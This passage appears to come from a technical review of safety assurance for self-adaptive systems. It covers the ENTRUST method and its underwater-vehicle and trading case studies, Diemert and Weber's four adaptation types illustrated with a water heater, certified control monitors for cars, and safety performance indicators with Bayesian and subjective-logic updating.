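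In stage 4 of ENTRUST, engineers connect the checked controller model to a virtual machine, a program that runs the model directly. This avoids the usual step of translating the model into code, where programmers could make mistakes. Calinescu and colleagues tested the virtual machine thoroughly but did not prove it correct. For UPPAAL and PRISM, they rely on testing evidence, the programs' long record of successful use and their own experience with both.

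In stage 5, the engineers install the system and choose its initial configuration. The underwater vehicle starts at zero speed with all its sensors off, so it satisfies R4 until the controller finds a better configuration.

### The argument pattern

Stage 3 produces the incomplete argument. It begins with an argument pattern in Goal Structuring Notation, whose top claim is that the system satisfies its requirements. Two claims support it:

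- The current configuration meets the requirements.
- If a change means that it no longer does, the controller will find and adopt another configuration that does.

The claim about the current configuration has a subclaim for each requirement, with a slot for the result of the check. The pattern also refers to two arguments that engineers make elsewhere. One is that the vehicle carries out the controller's commands correctly. The other is that changing the configuration does not introduce errors. The evidence for this second argument includes the UPPAAL results and the tests of the virtual machine.

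For the underwater vehicle, the engineers can fill the slot for R4, the only safety requirement in the example, before the vehicle enters the water, because the UPPAAL result holds for every configuration. The slots for R1, R2 and R3, which cover measurements, energy and cost, stay empty until the vehicle is operating, as does the slot for the name of the current configuration. The method also allows engineers to put a safety requirement in one of these open slots, such as a limit on the probability of a collision, but neither of the two case studies does this.

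No one can guarantee the claim about future configurations, because no configuration meets R1 if all three sensors fail. The evidence supports the weaker claim that the controller will adopt a suitable configuration if it finds one in time and will otherwise stop the vehicle.

### When sensor 3 slows down

The vehicle is travelling in configuration (0, 1, 1, 2.8) when sensor 3 develops a fault and its rate drops from 4 measurements per second to 1.

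| Sensor | Rate (per second) | Energy per measurement (J) | Energy to switch on (J) | Energy to switch off (J) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 3.0 | 10 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 2.4 | 8 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 4, then 1 | 2.1 | 5 | 1 |

At 2.8 metres per second, the vehicle takes about 3.6 seconds to travel 10 metres. Before the fault, sensors 2 and 3 together took 8 measurements per second, or about 29 per 10 metres. After the fault, they took 5 per second, or about 18 per 10 metres, which is below the required 20 even if every measurement is accurate. Calinescu and colleagues put the number of accurate measurements at 13.

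In Stage 6, the monitor registers the new rate, and the analyser uses PRISM to check every configuration on its list. The list has 147 configurations, which combine the seven ways to have at least one sensor on with 21 possible speeds between 1 and 5 metres per second. The analyser discards those that break R1 or R2 and calculates the cost function for the rest, with weights of 1 for energy and 200 for time. The configuration (1, 1, 0, 3.2) has the lowest value. The planner then lists the steps: switch sensor 1 on, switch sensor 3 off and increase the speed to 3.2 metres per second.

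The vehicle speeds up after the fault because sensor 1 is faster than sensor 3 was, which raises the rate from 8 to 9 measurements per second. For any set of sensors, a higher speed also reduces both parts of the cost, because the vehicle finishes sooner and the sensors run for less time. The best speed is therefore the highest one that still gives 20 accurate measurements per 10 metres. At 3.2 metres per second, the vehicle takes about 28 measurements per 10 metres, and PRISM calculates that the expected number of accurate ones is 21. At 3.4, the next speed on the list, the expected number would be just below 20.

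The new configuration also stays well within the energy limit. The measurements use about 77 joules per 10 metres, and switching the two sensors adds 11 joules once.

In stage 7, the software writes "(1, 1, 0, 3.2)" wherever the argument refers to the current configuration, and fills the slot for R1 with "measurements: 21". It fills the slots for R2 and R3 in the same way. The reasoning stays the same when the configuration and results change.

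The software keeps every version of the argument, so an auditor can later check why the vehicle was in a particular configuration. Calinescu and colleagues suggest that in other systems a person could approve major changes before they take effect. That is impossible for a vehicle out of contact, so nobody reads the completed argument before the vehicle acts on it.

The figure of 21 accurate measurements per 10 metres is an average. R1 requires the vehicle to take at least 20 for every 10 metres, but PRISM only checks that the expected number is at least 20. If measurements are as irregular as the Markov chain assumes, a vehicle that averages 21 would take fewer than 20 on more than a third of its 10-metre stretches. Real sensors may be more regular, and an average may be good enough for a temperature survey. For a safety requirement, engineers would probably want a limit on the probability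 of taking too few.

### How the vehicle did in simulation

Calinescu and colleagues simulated a 2,100-second mission in which sensors slowed down and recovered. They also calculated what would happen to a vehicle that kept its initial configuration throughout.

| Fault | Sensors the controller chose | Speed it chose (m/s) | Accurate measurements per 10 m without adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor 3 slows down | 1 and 2 | 3.2 | 13 |
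| Sensor 2 slows down | 1 and 3 | 3.1 | 15 |
| Sensors 2 and 3 slow down | 1 | 2.1 | 7 |

The adaptive vehicle met its requirements in each case. While the faulty sensors were off, the controller briefly switched them on from time to time to check whether they had recovered, and it returned to the initial configuration once they had.

Keeping all three sensors on would provide enough measurements, but Calinescu and colleagues found that it would exceed the energy limit. At 2.8 metres per second and normal rates, the measurements alone would use about 118 joules per 10 metres, and the model also includes the energy used to switch the sensors on.

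A vehicle that cannot adapt at all is a weak baseline, because a few fixed rules, such as "if sensor 3 slows down, use sensor 1 instead", would probably have handled these faults too. ENTRUST should be more useful when there are too many combinations of faults for engineers to write and check a rule for each.

Further simulations covered vehicles with three to six sensors, using 30 runs for each number of sensors and random values for the cost weights and energy use. The controller found a configuration that met the requirements whenever one existed, and otherwise stopped the vehicle.

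### A currency-trading system

The other case study is based on software that a European brokerage uses for trading currencies. It relies on six online services, such as one that monitors the market and one that places orders. With two providers for each service, there are 2⁶ = 64 configurations. The whole process must succeed with a probability of at least 0.9 and take no more than 5 seconds, while using as little money and time as possible. If the controller finds no suitable configuration within 2 seconds, the system skips the order so that it does not trade on outdated prices.

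In one test, the reliability of the market-watching service fell from 0.976 to 0.9. The controller switched to a more reliable provider that charged twice as much, and it switched back when the original service recovered. PRISM then calculated a probability of success of 0.926, and the software put this figure in the slot for the reliability requirement.

The same controller templates and argument pattern worked for both the vehicle and the online services, but engineers had to write new models of the controlled systems and new planning steps. Calinescu and colleagues tested a prototype of the trading software, not the brokerage's own system, on a single computer with simulated faults.

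### How long the checks take

The UPPAAL checks before deployment took several minutes for most properties and less than 12 minutes for the slowest. Engineers run them only once, so the time hardly matters.

The PRISM checks have to finish while the system is operating. On a laptop, checking all 147 configurations of the vehicle took less than 1.5 seconds, or about 10 milliseconds each. Checking the 64 configurations of the trading system took up to almost 2 seconds, and that system's deadline is 2 seconds.

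The time needed to check every configuration grows exponentially with the size of the system. A vehicle with *n* sensors and 21 speeds has 21 · (2ⁿ − 1) configurations, so six sensors give 1,323. Checking them at 10 milliseconds each would take about 13 seconds, and longer in practice because the model also grows. With five providers for each service, the trading system would have 15,625 configurations and take about 8 minutes to check. Calinescu and colleagues conclude that their version of ENTRUST suits systems with up to a few hundred configurations.

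A slow check does not by itself violate R4, because the vehicle stops after 2 seconds. But a vehicle that stops after every small change is not very useful, and neither is a trading system that keeps skipping orders.

There are several ways to save time. In earlier work on a similar vehicle, members of the same team stored recent results and checked likely future configurations in advance. In many cases, this cut the average time by more than a factor of ten. Another option is parametric model checking, which Gerasimou and Zhao (2026), in *Leveraging System-Level Observations to Inform Bayesian Learning of Model Parameters*, describe. Software does the hard part before deployment and produces a formula. For the agent that may retry its task, the formula is

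*p* = *a*/(1 − *bq*)

where *a* is the chance of success on each try, *b* the chance of running out of time and *q* the chance of trying again. When one of these values changes during operation, the software only has to put the new number into the formula. For complicated models, however, it may be impossible to obtain such a formula. *Probabilistic Model Checking* (2025), a survey of the field, also mentions methods that check a whole family of similar models together, which researchers have used for the configurations of self-adaptive systems.

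### What ENTRUST takes for granted

ENTRUST covers the controller and its decisions. Calinescu and colleagues assume that the requirements are right, complete and correctly translated into formulas, and that other engineers have argued for this elsewhere. They also assume that the controlled system works correctly and that this has been argued for elsewhere. If the vehicle's motor does not respond to a command to stop, the vehicle keeps moving even though the proof of R4 still holds for the controller.

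They also assume that engineers have identified the ways in which the system can fail. The vehicle's monitor reacts only to changes in the sensors' measurement rates. Suppose sensor 2 keeps taking four measurements per second but begins to report the wrong salinity. Its rate has not changed, so the monitor does not start a new analysis, and the argument still contains "measurements: 21".

The method needs a fail-safe configuration that the system can adopt at any time and keep for a while. For the vehicle, this means standing still, and engineers have to show that doing so is safe where the vehicle operates. The time between changes must also be long compared with the time the checks take. If a sensor's rate changed every second, the controller would always be working with old information.

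Finally, the numbers in the models have to be accurate. The vehicle's result of 21 is only one above the minimum, and it implies that about 75% of the measurements are accurate at 3.2 metres per second. If the true figure were 71%, the vehicle would average just under 20 and break R1, so the argument that it met the requirement would be wrong.

Calinescu and colleagues, who designed ENTRUST, judged the quality of the completed arguments themselves. They compared the arguments with the guidance in safety standards and found them well structured, with direct evidence for the main claim. Two of the six researchers, Habli and Kelly, had worked on assurance cases before, so this is an informed opinion, but no independent assessor took part. They name this as a limitation and planned a controlled experiment on how usable the method is for other engineers.

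### Checking with uncertain numbers

Some later work by members of the team deals with inaccurate models. *Engineering Trustworthy Self-Adaptive Software*, like most work of this kind, uses a single number for each rate in the model. Zhao, Gerasimou and colleagues (2023) warn in *Bayesian Learning for the Robust Verification of Autonomous Robots* that errors in such numbers can grow during the calculation and lead a robot to choose the wrong configuration, so they use ranges instead.

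A common way to estimate a rate is to combine an initial estimate with observations:

λ = (*t*₀λ₀ + *n*)/(*t*₀ + *t*)

Here λ₀ is the initial estimate, *n* is the number of events in *t* seconds of observation, and *t*₀ sets the weight of the initial estimate, as if it came from *t*₀ seconds of earlier observation. Suppose the vehicle's engineers expect sensor 3 to take 4 measurements per second and give this estimate the weight of 10 seconds of data (*t*₀ = 10). The sensor then slows to 1 per second. After 10 seconds it has taken 10 measurements, and the estimate is (40 + 10)/20 = 2.5 per second, still far too high. With a smaller *t*₀, the software would detect the fault sooner but also react more to chance variations.

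Zhao and colleagues let engineers give ranges for both λ₀ and *t*₀. If the expected rate is between 3.5 and 4.5 per second and is given the same weight as 5 to 10 seconds of observation, the same observations give an estimated rate between about 1.8 and 2.75 per second. The model checker then calculates a range for each requirement, and the controller can base its decision on the worse end.

Even this range does not contain the true rate of 1. It reflects the engineers' doubt about their initial estimate, but they only considered values from when the sensor was working. The method reduces false precision but still needs a way to discard old information after a sudden fault.

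Rare events need different treatment because a robot may never have had a serious accident to count. For these, Zhao and colleagues ask engineers only for partial beliefs. In their example, the engineers are about 88% sure that the rate of catastrophic damage is below roughly 10⁻⁸ and about 98% sure that it is below roughly 10⁻⁷. Many sets of beliefs fit these two statements, so the method calculates the lowest and highest estimates that any of them could give after a period without accidents. These estimates are only as reliable as the engineers' two statements.

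Zhao and colleagues simulated an underwater robot that inspects and cleans the chains that hold floating wind turbines in place. The probability that it damages itself or a chain during the mission must not exceed 5%, and the robot must have enough energy to finish. Before each attempt to clean a chain, it checks which plans for the remaining chains meet both requirements and picks one that cleans as many chains as possible. At the third chain, all eight plans it considered were acceptable. Seven were still acceptable after one failed attempt, and five were after a second. The third attempt succeeded. If it had kept failing, the robot would eventually have run out of acceptable plans and moved on to the next chain.

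This is closer to a safety case than the original example, because the calculation during operation concerns the probability of serious damage. Computing time also grows exponentially with the number of chains here, and the model checker accounts for nearly all of it.

### Where the initial estimates come from

All these calculations need an initial estimate, which engineers may find hard to provide. Few people could say how likely a fruit-picking robot is to miss a fruit on a single attempt, but its owner may know that it eventually picks 80% of the fruit. Gerasimou and Zhao work backwards from this kind of knowledge to the numbers in the model.

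In their example, the robot reaches the right position with probability 0.9. It then misses the fruit with probability *x*, and after a miss it tries again with probability *y*. Its overall chance of success is

0.9(1 − *x*)/(1 − 0.9*xy*)

Many pairs of values fit a success rate of 80%. The robot might miss 20% of the time and try again after 56% of its misses, or miss 30% of the time and try again after 79%. With the operation times in the example, the robot would average 3.7 seconds per fruit in the first case and 4.6 in the second, so timing data can show which pair is closer to the truth. The software searches for values that fit all the available data, and engineers can then use those values to predict unmeasured quantities such as energy use.

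Gerasimou and Zhao tested the method on a case where they knew the right answers, and the average estimates were within 0.004 of them. They also applied it to the currency-trading system. The method works entirely before deployment and supplies a starting point for methods that learn during operation. The search can find numbers that fit the past data even if the structure of the model is wrong.

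The analysis may also need more than one model. In the 2025 paper with the retrying agent, Calinescu and colleagues present ULTIMATE, a tool that checks several connected models together. One of their examples is a robot that helps a person with restricted mobility put on a coat. Machine-learning software monitors whether the person is comfortable, and the robot decides whether to dress them quickly or slowly. The risk of failure depends on how often the software misjudges the person's comfort, so one model's result becomes an input to another.

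Some of these dependencies are circular. The robot can use a fast classifier or a slower, more accurate one. How often it uses each depends on how accurate the monitoring is overall, which depends on which classifier it uses. ULTIMATE works out which models it has to solve together. It can estimate the classifiers' error rates from test data, logs and expert knowledge, whereas the model of the underwater vehicle takes the accuracy of each sensor as given. The estimates may be wrong if people at home behave differently from people in the tests.

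### From simulation to real use

Calinescu and colleagues acknowledge that ENTRUST had not been through the real-world trials needed before anyone could approach a regulator. Companies that develop self-adaptive systems had given them feedback and were using the method to plan future projects, which is some evidence of interest but not of field use. The chain-cleaning robot was also a simulation, and Gerasimou and Zhao tested their method on models.

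Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues (2025), who are outside the ENTRUST team, take up parts of the idea in *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases*. They cite ENTRUST and propose a framework that covers a system's design, operation and later updates. Their software rewrites the affected parts of an argument whenever a PRISM result changes, but engineers still have to link the results of a second model checker by hand. They demonstrate the approach on an imagined robot that patrols a nuclear store and measures radiation. The robot slows down when the radiation passes one threshold and stops to wait for recovery when it passes a higher one.

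So far they have built only the design part. For operation, they plan monitors that reopen a claim when one of its assumptions fails or when confidence in it drops below a set level, such as 95%. A person would then review the important claims, while software could renew the evidence for minor ones. ENTRUST's software instead completes the argument without waiting for human review, which is faster but gives no one a chance to notice that the model no longer fits the vehicle.

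## Which kinds of adaptation need a changing safety case

ENTRUST completes its argument again after every configuration change. Many systems do not need this, because some adaptations cannot affect safety and engineers can check others in advance. In 2022, Diemert and Weber proposed sorting adaptations into four types by how they affect the system's safety and its safety case.

Diemert and Weber call a self-adaptive system safety-critical if its controlled system is. A controlled system is safety-critical if its wrong, unintended or badly timed action could contribute to a hazard, or if its failure to act could make one worse. A configuration is safe if adopting it does not put the controlled system in a hazardous state or help to put it there. A safe configuration may still perform badly, such as one that makes a water heater deliver lukewarm water.

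### The water heater

Diemert and Weber use the example of a water heater whose only hazard is water flowing out at more than 90 °C for more than 2 seconds. A thermostat measures the temperature and sets the heating power. Its settings, called gains, determine how strongly it reacts when the water is too cold or too hot. The controller changes these gains during operation.

| Type | Example | What changes in the safety case during operation |
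|---|---|---|
| 0: non-interference | The controller changes the gains, but a separate monitor cuts the power if the water gets too hot | Nothing |
| I: static assurance | The controller picks from a list of gains that are safe in all operating conditions | Nothing except which gains are in use |
| II: constrained assurance | The controller picks from a list of gains, some of which are safe only at certain flow rates | The conditions for the current gains, and the evidence that they hold |
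| III: dynamic assurance | The controller retrains a neural network that sets the heating power | The evidence that the new network is safe, and sometimes the argument |

The types describe a controller that works as intended, so engineers have to look for faults in it separately. *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (Diemert and Weber, 2023) lists the faults to look for in each type.

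### Settings that engineers can approve in advance

A simplified heater shows where Type I ends and Type II begins. Suppose each setting is just a limit *P* on the heating power. Once the temperature has settled, the water leaves at

*T* = *T*₀ + *P*/(*cm*)

where *T*₀ is the temperature of the incoming water, *m* is the flow in kilograms per second and *c* is the heat needed to warm a kilogram of water by one degree, about 4,190 joules. Suppose the incoming water is never warmer than 25 °C and the heater runs only when at least 3 litres a minute flow through it.

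With a limit of 13 kilowatts, the water leaves at 87 °C or less, whatever the flow. This setting is safe in all operating conditions, so it can go on a Type I list. The safety case has to show that every setting on the list is safe and that the controller cannot apply any other. The controller could apply another setting if, for instance, a memory fault corrupted the list or the part that applies the settings made a mistake.

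With a limit of 24 kilowatts, water flowing at 6 litres a minute leaves at about 82 °C, but at 3 litres a minute it would pass 90 °C and keep heating up. Engineers can approve this setting in advance only on the condition that the flow is at least 6 litres a minute, which makes it Type II. Their safety case must state the condition and show that the controller can tell whether it holds. Before applying the setting, the controller adds evidence to the safety case that the condition holds.

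The condition has to be checked repeatedly while the heater runs. Suppose someone half closes the tap while the heater is running at 24 kilowatts, and the flow drops from 6 to 3 litres a minute. If the heater holds 1 litre of well-mixed water, the temperature passes 90 °C after about 3 seconds, and the hazard occurs 2 seconds later. The controller therefore has less than 5 seconds to register the change and reduce the power. In their analysis of the water heater, Diemert and Weber identify a late flow measurement as one way the controller could cause overheating.

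Engineers can prepare the changing parts of a Type II argument in advance. *Confidence in Dynamic Assurance Cases* (Diemert, 2026) describes AC-ROS, a framework for robots in which engineers write the whole argument before deployment, including optional modules. Software then switches these modules on or off to match the robot's current configuration.

### Settings that nobody can approve in advance

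A controller that retrains a neural network during operation produces a network that did not exist when the engineers wrote the safety case. The engineers can only argue in advance that the controller will assess each new network properly, reject any that it cannot show to be safe, and always have a fail-safe configuration available. The assessment of a particular network enters the safety case later. Type III also requires safety performance indicators, measured quantities that count against a claim when they cross a threshold.

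The assessment may take a lot of testing. If a network completes 3,000 independent simulated uses of the heater without any overheating, engineers can be 95% confident that overheating occurs in fewer than 1 use in 1,000, provided the simulation is realistic. After the next retraining, they have to run all the tests again. In *Certified Control*, Jackson, Richmond and colleagues (2021) cite an estimate that a driverless car would have to cover 275 million miles to show with 95% confidence that its fatality rate is lower than that of human drivers, and they note that any change to the code invalidates this evidence.

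The fail-safe configuration can go wrong too, for instance if the controller adopts it too late. The controller's goals can also conflict. Diemert and Weber give the example of DeltaIoT, a wireless sensor network that alerts a building's security staff. If interference weakens the signal and no configuration satisfies all the controller's goals, the controller may do nothing. Some sensors then cannot transmit, and the staff do not find out about an incident.

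### Independent monitors

A monitor that cuts the heater's power avoids most of this work. If it is reliable, it prevents overheating whatever the gains are, so even retraining the network becomes a Type 0 adaptation. Engineers justify the monitor once, and the safety case stays the same when the network changes.

Developers still have to show that cutting the power stops the overheating in time and that the adaptive part cannot disable the monitor. Diemert and Weber warn that even software that only takes measurements can interfere, for example by making so many requests that a critical task runs short of processor time. A monitor with its own sensor and processor avoids this but costs more.

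A person can sometimes act as the monitor. Calinescu and colleagues cite British aviation rules that allowed unmanned aircraft of up to 20 kilograms to use self-adaptation in functions such as collision avoidance, as long as the aircraft stayed within sight of its operator.

The monitor has to be very reliable, which is practical only if it is simple. Jackson and colleagues give the example of seL4, a verified operating system core with about 10,000 lines of code. Its proof of correctness runs to about 200,000 lines and took 25 to 30 person-years. The water heater's monitor is simple because it only has to compare a temperature with a limit, but a car's monitor has the more complex task of detecting what is on the road.

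Jackson and colleagues want a car's monitor to be simple enough to verify, to intervene only when necessary, and to prevent collisions across a wide range of normal conditions. They argue that a conventional monitor cannot meet all three requirements. Automatic emergency braking uses radar and is fairly simple, but it may brake too late. A monitor that uses the car's full object-recognition software could assess the situation better, but that software is too complex to verify.

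A crude monitor, for example, might brake the car whenever at least a tenth of the points from its laser scanner are close. Heavy snow would then stop the car on an empty road, but a motorcycle covering less than a tenth of the view would not. Filtering out snowflakes would help but would make the monitor much harder to verify.

### Certified control

Jackson and colleagues' solution, certified control, leaves the difficult work to the car's main driving software. Each time this software proposes an action, it must give the monitor a certificate containing the action, sensor readings selected to support it, and sometimes an interpretation of those readings. The sensors digitally sign their readings, so the software can select readings but cannot forge them. The monitor only checks the certificate, which is much easier than producing it. Unlike a ConSert, this certificate covers a single action.

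In snow, the driving software removes the laser points that it attributes to snowflakes and submits the rest to the monitor. The monitor checks that these points are all beyond the car's stopping distance, span the whole lane and have only small gaps between them. If so, nothing both taller and wider than the gaps can be within the stopping distance. If the software mistakes a fallen branch for snow and removes its points, it leaves a gap, and the monitor rejects the certificate.

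This worked on a one-tenth-scale model car, with confetti as snow and plastic cables as branches. Jackson and colleagues proved by hand that the monitor's code was correct, and used an automated solver to check the geometry for up to 100 points. The monitor has 32 lines of code. The software that produces the certificate has 2,162, all but 98 of them in two general-purpose libraries, so the driving software in this test was not very complicated. But a monitor that did its own snow filtering would have needed similar libraries, which engineers would have had to verify.

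The monitor can only enforce the rule its designers chose. It cannot distinguish a paper bag from a rock of the same size, and it may accept a certificate when there is a tall, thin pole ahead. A fault in the driving software can also lead to a bad certificate and make the car brake on an empty road. Needless braking on a motorway could cause a crash, whereas needlessly cutting the power to a water heater leaves someone without hot water. Retraining the driving software is therefore no longer strictly Type 0, because a worse version could cause more needless braking.

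Fraunhofer's *The Story of Resilience, Part 4* argues that intelligent functions need intelligent safety mechanisms rather than simple monitors. These mechanisms can themselves adapt to an uncertain environment, and might intervene less often without being less safe. But their adaptations would affect safety, so engineers would have to treat them as Type I, II or III.

### Where conditional safety certificates fit

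ConSerts are close to Type II, because engineers approve the guarantees in advance and only the conditions are checked during operation.

The fit was worse under the 2022 version of the scheme, in which Diemert and Weber required each new Type II configuration to make stricter assumptions about the system or its environment than the one before. Taken literally, this rule would let the robot arm that works beside a person speed up when the person leaves but not slow down when the person comes back, because the slower speed requires weaker assumptions about where people are.

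In 2023, Diemert and Weber limited this rule to a special case, Type IIb. Other Type II systems may now return to an earlier configuration whenever the conditions for that configuration hold, as the robot arm must.

ConSerts still go beyond Type II in one respect. A Type II controller picks from a list of configurations that engineers have analysed, but nobody has analysed every pair of tractor and baler. Diemert and Weber also criticise ConSerts and most similar methods for assuming that the controller carries out its adaptations correctly. For example, the software might correctly work out that the baler is no longer allowed to steer the tractor, but a fault might leave automatic steering on.

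### Where ENTRUST fits

ENTRUST is harder to classify because engineers list the underwater vehicle's configurations before its mission, which suggests Type I or II, but the software checks them against most of the requirements only during the mission.

Diemert and Weber classify a version of this vehicle as Type III because its software generates and verifies the options during operation. Their 2023 definition of Type III covers both options that engineers cannot list in advance and options that they can list but cannot show to be safe before deployment. The vehicle's configurations fall into the second group.

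The classification depends on what counts as a hazard. Calinescu and colleagues treat the vehicle's fail-safe stop as the only safety requirement, and they verified it before deployment. So, as in Type I, the safety part of the argument does not change during the mission. Diemert and Weber also count missing and inaccurate data as hazards, so the choice of sensors and speed affects safety.

Whether the safety case must change also depends on when the calculations are done. Suppose the vehicle travels at 3.2 metres per second with sensors 1 and 2 on, and 75% of their measurements are accurate. To get 20 accurate measurements per 10 metres, the two sensors together must take at least 8.5 measurements a second. Engineers could work out this minimum rate for every configuration before the mission, and the controller would only have to compare it with the measured rates. This would make the vehicle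 Type II without changing its configurations or behaviour. Engineers who want to avoid a Type III safety case can therefore start by checking how much they can calculate in advance.

### Uses of the scheme since 2022

In their 2022 paper, Diemert and Weber acknowledged that they had not validated the scheme. The main application since then is their own 2023 work, which added the four types to STPA, Leveson's hazard analysis method, so that an adaptation's type determines which faults engineers look for. They found 8 potentially unsafe control actions in the water heater, 29 in the sensor network and 45 in the underwater vehicle. These counts do not show that Type III adaptations are more dangerous, because the water heater is also by far the simplest of the three systems. Diemert and Weber did not test whether other analysts would get the same results, or whether the types help engineers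 find more hazards than STPA alone.

*Modeling Safe Adaptation Spaces for Self-Adaptive Systems Using Contextual Safety Concept Trees* (Kreutz, Weiss and Trapp, 2025) proposes a way to model the configurations that a system can safely choose from, and describes safety verification for self-adaptive systems as unresolved. In his 2026 dissertation, Diemert still calls the assurance of such systems an open research challenge.

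The four types also don't account for how serious a hazard is. A water heater that may scald someone and a car that may hit a pedestrian could both be Type II, but the car needs much stronger evidence. Engineers have to decide separately how strong the evidence must be, for example by using integrity levels. *User-Guided Evolution* (2026), which deals with software that users help to change, lists possible sources of evidence, namely testing, static analysis, runtime monitoring, formal methods and human review. According to the paper, a key research challenge is matching these sources to the level of risk while keeping the work practical for software that changes continuously.

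## How monitoring in operation updates a safety case

A safety case can be wrong even when the system's configuration has not changed. The warehouse robot's brakes may wear, staff may start taking a shortcut across its path, or the makers may have overestimated its detection range. The robot has not adapted, so nothing prompts anyone to review the argument.

*Dynamic Safety Cases for Through-Life Safety Assurance* (2015), by Ewen Denney, Ganesh Pai and Ibrahim Habli, proposes that engineers link the claims in a safety argument to operating data that could weaken them, watch the data, and revise the argument or the system when the data cross a threshold. In the first of four stages, the robot's engineers would identify a claim they are unsure of, such as that the robot stops within 1.2 metres. They would then monitor the claim by recording every stopping distance, analyse whether the measurements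 still support it, and respond, perhaps by replacing the brakes or lowering the speed limit.

The 2015 paper presents a general framework. In *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (2024), Daniel Ratiu and colleagues object that it does not explain how to define the monitors, respond to a violation or link the violation to the safety case.

Safety contracts can link monitoring in operation to the safety case. Jaradat and Punnekkat, in *Using Safety Contracts to Verify Design Assumptions During Runtime*, take the example of a driverless factory vehicle that could lose its ability to detect obstacles. A fault tree combines handbook failure rates for the vehicle's components into a probability of 7.36 × 10⁻⁸ per hour for this failure, below the limit of 10⁻⁷. Engineers pick out the components that matter most, calculate how far each failure rate could rise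 before the total passed the limit, and write that maximum into a contract. If the observed rate exceeds the maximum, engineers follow the contract's references to the parts of the fault tree and the safety case that they need to revisit.

This works only for parts that fail often enough for their failures to be counted. The vehicle's control system has a handbook failure rate of 4 × 10⁻¹³ and a maximum of 3.41 × 10⁻¹². If these are hourly rates, the chance of even one failure among a thousand vehicles running day and night for ten years would be about 1 in 3,300 at the maximum rate.

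### Safety performance indicators

A safety performance indicator links a measured quantity to a claim in the safety case. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (Denney and Pai, 2024) defines an indicator as a metric, a threshold and an exposure, which is the amount of operation over which to count. In "at most 2 failures in 10 uses", the metric is the number of failures, the threshold is 2 and the exposure is 10 uses.

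Ordinary performance indicators measure how well a system does its job. If the robot delivers fewer shelves per hour, no claim in the safety case becomes false, but if it takes 1.5 metres to stop, the claim about braking is false. The indicator has to match the wording of the claim. If the average stopping distance is 1 metre, one stop in a hundred could still take 1.5 metres.

In *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, Benjamin Herd and his colleagues at Fraunhofer IKS distinguish lagging indicators from leading ones. Lagging indicators count outcomes such as accidents, system failures or interventions by a human driver. Leading indicators give earlier signs of trouble, such as the number of objects a car's software classifies with low confidence. A count of accidents may stay at zero for years while the risk grows. Leading indicators produce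 data much sooner, but engineers have to argue that these indicators are connected to harm.

The indicators also need to be checked, because if the robot's data recorder fails, it will record no violations even if they occur. Ratiu and colleagues therefore propose a separate argument that the indicators are sufficient and that the operator collects, analyses and responds to violations. They also add monitors that check the indicators themselves.

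### Bayesian updating and practical drift

Denney and Pai's example is an aircraft that taxis along a runway by itself, using a neural network to estimate its position from optical sensor data. The danger is that it runs off the side of the runway. One safeguard disengages the neural network when the aircraft strays from the centreline. The safeguard worked in 24 of 32 flight tests. All the figures in the example are illustrative.

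Bayesian updating combines this record with new data, much as in the earlier calculation of a sensor's rate. With the probability distribution that Denney and Pai choose, this amounts to adding up the counts:

*p* = (*s* + *y*)/(*t* + *n*)

Here *s* is the number of successes in *t* tests before deployment, and *y* is the number of successes in *n* uses afterwards. The first estimate is 24/32, or 0.75. Suppose the operators want to get aircraft off the runway faster, so they let the neural network stray further before the safeguard disengages it. In the next 10 taxi operations, the safeguard fails 4 times by the original standard, so the estimate falls to 30/42, or 0.71.

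Denney and Pai insist on counting failures by the original standard, even though the operators have relaxed it in practice. If failures were counted by the relaxed standard, the count would not show the increase in risk that relaxing it caused.

The new estimates raise the probability of leaving the runway from 1.6 × 10⁻⁵ to 2.4 × 10⁻⁵, which is still in the "low" risk category. If the operators then also delay emergency braking, the probability rises to 2.4 × 10⁻⁴, which is 15 times the approved level and above the target, even if no aircraft has left the runway. Denney and Pai call this practical drift, in which people gradually use up the safety margins for good operational reasons and each step looks harmless because there have been no accidents.

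Choosing the threshold is difficult. In the example, more than 2 failures in 10 operations breach the indicator. But a safeguard that works 75% of the time, as this one did in the tests, would breach it in 47% of sets of ten operations, even with no change in the system. Operators might soon ignore such frequent alarms. Counting failures over a longer period would distinguish real changes from chance more reliably, but would delay the alarm.

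### Belief, disbelief and uncertainty

An estimate of 0.75 could come from 3 successes in 4 attempts or from 3,000 in 4,000. Subjective logic keeps this difference visible by dividing an opinion about a claim into belief *b*, disbelief *d* and uncertainty *u*, which add up to 1. Herd and colleagues calculate them with the standard formulas

*b* = *r*/*N*
*d* = *s*/*N*
*u* = *W*/*N*

where *N* = *r* + *s* + *W*. In these formulas, *r* is the number of observations that support the claim and *s* the number that count against it. *W* determines how quickly uncertainty shrinks as evidence comes in, and is usually 2 for a claim that can only be true or false. Without any observations, *u* is 1. Three successes in four attempts give a belief of 0.5 and an uncertainty of 0.33, whereas 3,000 in 4,000 give a belief of 0.75 and an uncertainty of 0.0005.

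An opinion also includes a base rate *a*, the probability one would assign to the claim without any evidence, often 0.5. The expected probability is *b* + *au*. With these usual values, it equals (*r* + 1)/(*r* + *s* + 2), which is also the Bayesian estimate when every probability is initially considered equally likely. So far, subjective logic gives the same result as the Bayesian method but presents it in a more informative way.

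### How a good record hides a recent change

Suppose the robot's makers treat each week as one observation, and count a violation if any stop that week took more than 1.2 metres.

| Record | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 clean weeks | 0.96 | 0 | 0.04 |
| 48 clean weeks, then 2 violations | 0.92 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 48 clean weeks, then 12 violations | 0.77 | 0.19 | 0.03 |

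Two bad weeks in a row barely lower the belief, even though they could mean that the brakes have just become defective. After 12 in a row it is still 0.77, and it would take 47 to bring it below 0.5. The formula ignores the order of the observations, which is reasonable as long as the brakes stay the same, but the makers want to find out whether they have.

One solution is to count only recent weeks. If eight of the last ten weeks were clean and two had violations, belief is 0.67. But even ten clean weeks give a belief of only 0.83, so a short record reflects changes quickly but can never justify much confidence.

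### Immediate refutation

Herd and colleagues keep the long record and add a penalty for each violation. They group observations into windows that do not overlap, form an opinion about each window, and update the claim with the rule

ω′ = ¬ω_SPI ⊠ (ω ⊕ ω_SPI)

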